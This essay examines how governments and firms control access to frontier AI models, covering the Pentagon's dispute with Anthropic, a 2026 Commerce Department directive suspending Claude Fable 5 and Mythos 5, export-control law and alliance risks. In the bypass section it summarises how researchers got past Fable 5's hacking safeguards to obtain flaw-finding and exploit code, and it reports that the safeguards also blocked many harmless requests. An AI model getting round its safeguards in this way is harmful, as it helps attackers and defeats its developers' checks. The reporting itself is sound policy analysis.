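The Pentagon also wanted to limit refusals. The Intercept, an American news site, sued under freedom of information law and obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies agreeing to this and says it rejected the language in a draft. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives some reasons to doubt OpenAI's account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. A separate page showed that both sides had signed a version with the same number on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The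 Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

It is still unclear which version the parties signed, but OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon proposed the clause. The request makes sense for a buyer that insists on all lawful uses, because permission in a contract is of little help if the model refuses the task.

Google's 2025 contract, like those of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, covered prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google's later classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose and says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly cannot veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks. On that account, Google names much the same dangers as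 Anthropic but lets the government decide whether a particular use is acceptable.

### The case for each side

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but the public has no such power over an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* sets out this argument for the America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. The paper adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a military risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

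The best example is the real-time call that Michael described, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's executives to discuss an exception. A firm could also add limits once an army depended on its model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Several suppliers with different rules would be worse, because commanders would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

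Anthropic's case is that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does and may decline to sell it for uses it thinks unsafe. Anthropic ruled out two uses in advance rather than asking to approve each mission, and its customer had worked within those limits for about two years while praising the product. Restricting the military to "lawful" uses also offers less protection than it seems to, because government lawyers often interpret the law in secret and courts may not review their interpretations for years.

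Both arguments have merit, but they support different remedies. If officials cannot accept a supplier's terms, they can buy from another, as Dunbar told the court. The accountability argument doesn't explain why they should also try to stop the supplier's unrelated business. Swingle answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and so could not use a milder measure. That claim is hard to reconcile with an order that kept Claude running for six months and an email saying that a deal was close.

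Retaliation could also reduce the supply of good technology. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked it what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the September ruling leaves other contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. A small company with a useful product might reasonably decide that a Pentagon contract is not worth the danger.

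Congress could take the decision away from both sides. Some members want it to set rules for military AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A statute on the two disputed uses would satisfy the government's demand for elected control and address much of Anthropic's worry about gaps in the law. It would also apply to every supplier, so no firm would lose business by insisting on the same limits.

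### Who gained leverage

The Pentagon won the immediate contest by replacing Claude and getting rival firms to accept "all lawful uses" or something close to it. How much a supplier can demand depends roughly on how much the buyer would lose by doing without it, and the Pentagon's loss was bearable because rivals were ready to take Anthropic's place.

The outcome might have been different if the other leading firms had insisted on the same two limits. The Pentagon would have had to accept them, rely on weaker models or try to compel the firms. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity, and their employers signed with the Pentagon. When several firms compete to supply an army, it can replace one that leaves, which also makes it hard for any one firm to impose conditions.

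Anthropic kept some leverage because its next model was unusually good. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on Claude Mythos. News reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. The government could do without Claude for summarising intelligence reports, but was less willing to give up a model that could find software flaws rival models missed.

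The government gained more leverage over the other firms. Before 2026, a company that refused a military use could expect to lose a contract, as Google did with Maven. Now it also risks a designation that a court has upheld and that could cost it many times the contract's value. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Unless the full court reverses the decision, an executive who wants the same two limits has good reason to raise them privately, before the military depends on the product, or not to raise them at all.

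## How a home government can cut off users abroad

In June 2026, the US government went beyond the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over what the company would sell to the government, and restricted what it could sell to everyone else. A letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

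### Chokepoints and surveillance

A chokepoint is a part of a network whose controller can cut off the many people who depend on it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use chokepoints against one another. Networks of trade, money and information tend to grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Private companies run many of these hubs, but they have to obey the state whose law governs them. That state can order the companies to refuse service to an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also make them reveal what passes through their hubs, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

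To cut off users abroad, a state needs a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that in financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could watch the traffic and cut countries off as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could get information from American companies without its allies' consent, but it had no institution that could demand another state's exclusion.

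Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. Scholars in the liberal tradition, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, worry less about hubs because a network can have several and none has to dominate. A customer who falls out with Anthropic, for example, can switch to OpenAI or Google. But all three companies answer to the US government, so switching is little help if Washington restricts them all.

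A developer that hosts its own closed model also receives every user's prompts, which can contain source code, legal advice or military plans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The home government can demand the company's records, so foreign customers have to trust both.

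### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general sale, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

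The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

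American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, and an internet address shows roughly where someone is, not whether an engineer in Boston is French or American. Business customers were even harder to screen because a company's software may send requests to a model automatically on behalf of staff of many nationalities, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Anthropic therefore shut out every customer, including Americans. The order also barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models. Anthropic's older models stayed available,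 but Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses with Fable 5 built into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

A week earlier, the White House had ordered US national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system their missions depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington had now made Anthropic cut off allied governments, which it would not let any supplier do to the United States. The European Union, for example, was offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

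On 26 June, Lutnick let more than a hundred approved companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". That same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The government evidently did not need to issue an order, because every firm had already seen what one could do.

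Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Washington therefore stopped using a chokepoint and gained some of the surveillance that Farrell and Newman describe, although Anthropic has to report only misuse, not all traffic.

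Foreign users did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. A company that has just lost its best product for almost three weeks is likely to ask the government before selling it abroad, even if the law no longer requires it.

### The reported bypass and Anthropic's reply

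The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both his account and Anthropic's. In his letter, Lutnick also cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

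Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. It gave other models the same task, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. The company had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a precaution. It said the Amazon researchers had bypassed some of this extra blocking but had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

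Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other researchers could repeat much of them with models sold to the public. If the results are right, the ban did not stop any foreign attacker from finding those particular flaws. They are weaker evidence of what a better bypass might expose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept ordinary customers from its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. An official who saw one safeguard fail within days of release might reasonably have worried that another would fail. But that worry applies to every powerful model with similar safeguards, and only Anthropic received an order.

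The bypass may not have been the only reason. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. It also mentions a security researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive research rather than a bypass. Political hostility is another possible motive, since the Pentagon was already fighting the company in court.

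Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, so the settlement left customers with a slightly less useful product.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules usually apply to listed items and destinations. A company that wants to send a controlled item abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for a licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company, in private, that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic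 "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, asks whether the department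 also skipped the consultation that the 2018 act requires.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a deemed export, and it is how the order could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 probably does not receive a "release" of anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees and hardly any customers. An answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to build or use another controlled item, such as a hacking tool. The order cut off access to the running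 model, which is the hardest of the three to fit under the rules.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the provider transferred no technology or source code to the user. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

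The department's best argument for treating access as a release is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, selling access is a slow way of transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the mere possibility of distillation turns access into a release. It points to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to something like its source code.

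No court settled the question while the ban was in force. Legion, a legal-technology start-up with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The department lifted the control a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The legal doubts did not protect foreign customers, because Anthropic complied within hours. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep selling while it waits for a judge, so a government can cut off access for weeks even if its legal authority is weak.

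### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had earlier tried a more predictable system. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40 per cent of their top speed. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

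The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, France and Germany, had preferential access to chips and weights. Countries under arms embargoes could get almost nothing, and those in between faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Several allies were unhappy to be in the middle group, but every government could look up which group it was in.

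The controls on weights would have affected mainly companies that wanted to keep a copy of a closed model in a foreign data centre. They did not apply to a user in Warsaw who sent prompts to a server in Virginia. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration said it would rescind the whole rule because it stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a control on Anthropic that did apply to such users and gave no preference to allies.

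### China's draft export controls

China could also use export controls to cut off users abroad. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed bans or limits on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical information systems. It would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

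The draft also covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts foreign customers who use a model over a network, and technology already made public through open releases or papers. Companies exporting open-source technology would go through a simpler licensing process.

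| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models covered | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very large or world-leading models, and those trained on sensitive data |
| Use over a network | Not covered | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| Treatment of countries | Three groups | All foreign users alike | No country named |
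| Outcome | Rescinded before its main obligations applied | Lifted after 18 days | Still a proposal, but some transfers need advance registration |

China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It calls its proposed changes to export controls routine and denies that they target any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry had reportedly been discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, since the summer. Trivium China, a research firm, thought these talks could change how Chinese companies release their model weights.

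Beijing could not recall copies of Kimi K3 that foreign users have already downloaded, but it could withhold the next version, so the effect of a cutoff would grow over months. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments which treat Chinese open models as insurance against a cutoff by Washington are relying on Beijing not to change its mind.

The exemption for network use could increase dependence on China. If companies found it hard to get permission to publish their largest models but easy to sell access to them, foreign users would move from running their own copies to using servers run by Chinese companies. Beijing would then be able to cut those users off and see their prompts, which it cannot do when they run the weights themselves. Much depends on how easy the simplified licences are to get in practice.

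### What a cut-off costs the home state

A cut-off costs the home state's firm money from the first day. Anthropic's statement on the directive described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the possibility that the government could switch off its models "whenever it sees fit" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) made the sale riskier. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick settlement too, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

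Rivals soon began courting worried customers. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, and the Japanese firm Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents these launches as responses to the directive. The marketing may have been a response, but no one could have trained the models that quickly, so the launches are poor evidence that the ban caused new investment.

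Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices explain some of it. OpenRouter's customers can also switch easily, unlike a ministry that has spent years fitting one model into its systems. Alternatives do exist for ordinary work, but the figures do not show how many customers left because of the directive.

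Satellite navigation shows how governments can respond when they fear being cut off. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that coercion drives customers away, and that repeated coercion does so faster. But Galileo took many years and a great deal of public money. A government that loses access to a model during a cyberattack has to use whatever else is available at the time. The threat of losing customers therefore restrains a home state only if its leaders care about the longer term.

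The directive also hurt the American laboratories' research. It excluded some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the bypass, and Lutnick readmitted the company's foreign staff to Mythos 5 before he lifted the wider ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and that the ban locked out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the problem, since the order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents and covered only one company's models.

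Much of this burden fell on Americans because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their systems call a frontier model, in case another order comes. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, the next ban could spare American users, and a president would have one less reason to hesitate before imposing it.

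## Why allies assume a firm shares its country's alliances, and where that fails

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France, a few days after the June 2026 directive cut their citizens off from Anthropic's newest models. Andrea Renda, who studies AI policy at the Centre for European Policy Studies, said the six governments other than Washington were "quite annoyed and upset", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*. Five of the six are in NATO with the United States, and Japan has a separate defence treaty with it. They had reason to expect better treatment than China, but they did not get it under the directive.

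Allies assume that a treaty with a firm's home state secures the firm's service. For that to hold, the home state has to stay willing to let its ally have the technology, and the firm has to go along with its home state. If either condition fails while the ally still needs the model, the treaty is little help.

### Why the assumption is plausible

A frontier firm has to obey its home state, which decides whom the firm may supply. An American company that wants to stay in business won't sell to North Korea at any price. An ally can therefore expect most restrictions not to apply to it. If an American company treats an ally badly, the ally can complain to Washington through embassies and military staffs that already work together.

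The firms also say they are on the side of democracies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Chatham House describes a wider trend towards "patriotic tech", in which cloud companies and laboratories such as OpenAI seek contracts with the Pentagon and allied defence ministries. It says they present themselves as supporting the aims of the US government and, "by extension", NATO. This assumes that a firm that supports the US government also supports its allies.

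Washington encourages allies to think this way. Its Pax Silica initiative aims to build an American-led bloc for AI and chips, and 35 countries have signed its AI declaration, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who announced the signatures, called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". By discouraging its partners from building their own AI, Washington is in effect telling them they can rely on American companies. Not all of them are convinced. A senior diplomat from the United Arab Emirates described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy".

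Meta's rules for Llama, its family of open-weight models, provide some of the best evidence for the assumption that a firm shares its country's alliances. Meta's standard policy forbids using the models for military purposes or espionage. In 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies, and late that year it did the same for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership.

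In September 2025 Meta also made Llama available to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, all close American partners. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government" (Kaplan, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

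Shared military systems give allies another reason to choose American suppliers. NATO bought its version of Maven partly because it works well with American headquarters. The companies Kaplan said would bring Llama to allied forces include Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin, which already supply the Pentagon. If allied and American forces fight together using the same software, Washington has a military interest in keeping it running.

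### What the treaty leaves out

The governments that signed NATO's founding treaty in 1949 promised to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The treaty does not oblige an American company to keep a product on sale. The company's directors answer to its owners, its contracts set out what each customer has bought, and it writes its own usage policies.

Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance a public purpose against profit. An allied defence ministry may well benefit from that purpose, but it has no right to enforce it. Export law doesn't guarantee supply either, because it mostly determines whom a company must refuse and rarely requires it to serve anyone. An alliance is therefore a good guide to which countries a firm is allowed to supply, but it is less reliable for predicting whether the firm will still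 be supplying them next year.

Even the Llama permissions matched America's alliances only roughly. By September 2025, Meta had named six of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States. Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, were not among them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. It makes an exception for end users of a finished product. Under that wording, a French ministry could buy a system containing one of these models from an American integrator, but a French start-up could not legally build such a system. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for a similar decision.

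Of the European Union's 27 members, 23 belong to NATO, so the clause limited companies in treaty allies. The firm did this by its own choice, which makes the clause a clearer test of the assumption than the better-known cases below. The harm was modest, since Europeans could use other models.

Then Meta changed its business strategy. In April 2026 it kept the weights of its new leading model, Muse Spark, private (Quartz, 2026). In August it returned to open models with Glimmer, a smaller series distilled from Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). An allied army that had built on Llama still had its copies, but it could no longer get the weights of Meta's best model, even though its government's treaty with the United States had not changed.

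Permission to use Meta's Llama followed alliance lines more closely than actual use did, since the licence did not keep the model from a rival's military researchers. GZERO Media reports that a Chinese team, some of whose members had ties to the People's Liberation Army, adapted Llama 2 into a military chatbot called ChatBIT.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The company said its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

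On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company," Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service and privacy principles, and mentioned no request from the US government, which was arming Israel at the time.

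A customer would have found it hard to predict when Microsoft would act. The company had promised not to look at customers' content, so its reviewers used its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see. The ban on mass surveillance had existed for years, but Microsoft enforced it only after journalists exposed the practice. Human Rights Watch (2025), Access Now and other groups also pressed the company in a private letter, which they published in October.

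The cut-off probably did little damage to Unit 8200. According to *The Guardian*'s follow-up, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. But stored recordings are fairly easy to move. A unit that had built its analysis around one company's model would also have had to replace prompts, agents and habits, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude.

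### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since early in the war with Russia. In the best-known account of what happened near Crimea in 2022, Walter Isaacson wrongly wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk secretly told engineers to switch off coverage as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet.

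Musk replied that coverage had never been active in those areas. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, the fleet's base, because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had asked Musk to enable the service and that he had declined, according to Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*. CNN and *The Washington Post* also corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023). According to the *Post*'s correction, Musk did disable coverage near Crimea at some earlier point, which differs from his own version, but in both accounts nobody cut a working connection during the attack.

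The corrected story is still a problem for the assumption, because a private citizen decided whether a country that the United States was arming could carry out a naval attack. Musk was consulting both American and Ukrainian officials at the time. According to the Kyiv Independent, he later cited US sanctions on Russia as a reason for not turning the service on, and said he would have turned it on if he had received a presidential directive. If that is true, the US government could have settled the matter but left it to the firm.

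A separate allegation, which rests on unnamed sources, is more serious because it involves withdrawing a service that soldiers were already using. Three people told Reuters that during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut near the town of Beryslav.

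Neither Ukraine nor Israel has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, so neither case tests whether American firms share their country's formal alliances. But both countries had American weapons and political support, and American companies still limited what they could do. A treaty might have made Microsoft or Musk more cautious about the political consequences, but it would not have changed Microsoft's terms of service or Musk's view of escalation.

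### American satellite imagery for Ukraine

In March 2025, President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyses imagery for the US government, then suspended Ukraine's access to its Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery portal. The portal gives more than 55 partner nations access to commercial satellite images bought by the US government, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025).

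The US government decided to block Ukraine's access, according to a statement from Maxar, the American company that hosts the portal, and the NGA confirmed it. Some headlines blamed Maxar, including DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025), although that article quotes the company's statement. Washington had bought the pictures, so it could stop sharing them without an export order or a dispute over Maxar's policies.

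Maxar said its other customers' programmes had not changed. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that the US government had not stopped their satellites from photographing Ukraine. The government had also never used its "shutter control" power to block sales of commercial imagery abroad. Ukraine therefore lost the images it received through Washington but could still buy images directly from commercial companies, as far as it could pay for them.

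Users reported on 12 March that access was returning, a day after talks between American and Ukrainian officials, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The suspension had lasted about five days, which is a long time for a soldier who needs to know whether a Russian unit has moved, though not for a mapping office.

Even a firm that fully obeyed its home state would not have protected Ukraine, because the home state itself had changed its policy. An ally that uses an AI model through an American government programme faces the equivalent risk. If the ally also had a separate contract with the developer, Washington would at least have to take a second step, such as an export order, to cut off all access.

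### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

A firm can also hold back a model without targeting any particular customer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its "misuse classifiers", the filters that detect harmful requests. He wrote that the existing classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

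Amodei announced a separate delay in training, and some news coverage treated the two as one. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that this did not change the availability of models already on sale. An allied ministry using Claude in December would have had the same models as before, and would have missed only those that Anthropic might otherwise have released.

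Both decisions were voluntary, and allied governments had no say in them. No security incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and Amodei said he might extend it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not object.

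An ally might well have supported the pause, since a model with weak filters can help people attack the ally's hospitals as well as defend them. The ally also had no grounds to complain of unequal treatment, because the general release was on hold for Americans too. But the home state can still gain an advantage, because Washington may learn from its pre-release reviews what a new model can do while its allies are waiting. Anthropic's *2028* made a similar point about China, arguing that the Communist Party would have had access to Claude Mythos Preview first if a Chinese laboratory had built it before an American one.

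That paper came out only six months before the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and opposed stopping its development, but he thought the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely. This is consistent with the earlier paper, because helping democracies stay ahead is one of several aims Anthropic has. An ally that relies on that aim has to allow for the others.

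A six-week delay could significantly affect a military balance. Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial" because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. It is about a third of the four-month lead over Chinese open models that Mozilla estimated. An ally can buy from other American firms if they keep releasing models, but it loses some of its advantage if they all slow down and Chinese developers don't.

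Amodei also suggested that Congress could let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted. Pausing would then be partly the home state's decision, and allied governments could at least raise it with a treaty partner.

### What a second decision-maker does to the odds

After the June directive, the columnist Ross Douthat warned that if other countries' economies came to depend on American models, the US government would control the "on-off switch" (The Straits Times, *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty*, 2026). The firm can also cut off access, so an ally that depends on its models needs both the firm and the US government to keep them available.

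Suppose the home state has a chance *s* of allowing service throughout a given year and the firm has a chance *f* of providing it. If the two decide independently, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of uninterrupted access for *n* years is

(*s* × *f*)^*n*.

With *s* and *f* both at 95 per cent, the chance for one year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Over ten years it falls to about 36 per cent. If the firm always follows the state, only the state's decision matters, and the ten-year figure is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An ally that wrongly assumes the firm will follow the state overestimates its ten-year chances by about 24 percentage points.

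| Yearly chance that the home state allows service | Ten years without interruption, if the firm always follows the state | Ten years without interruption, if the firm also has its own 95 per cent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 21 per cent |

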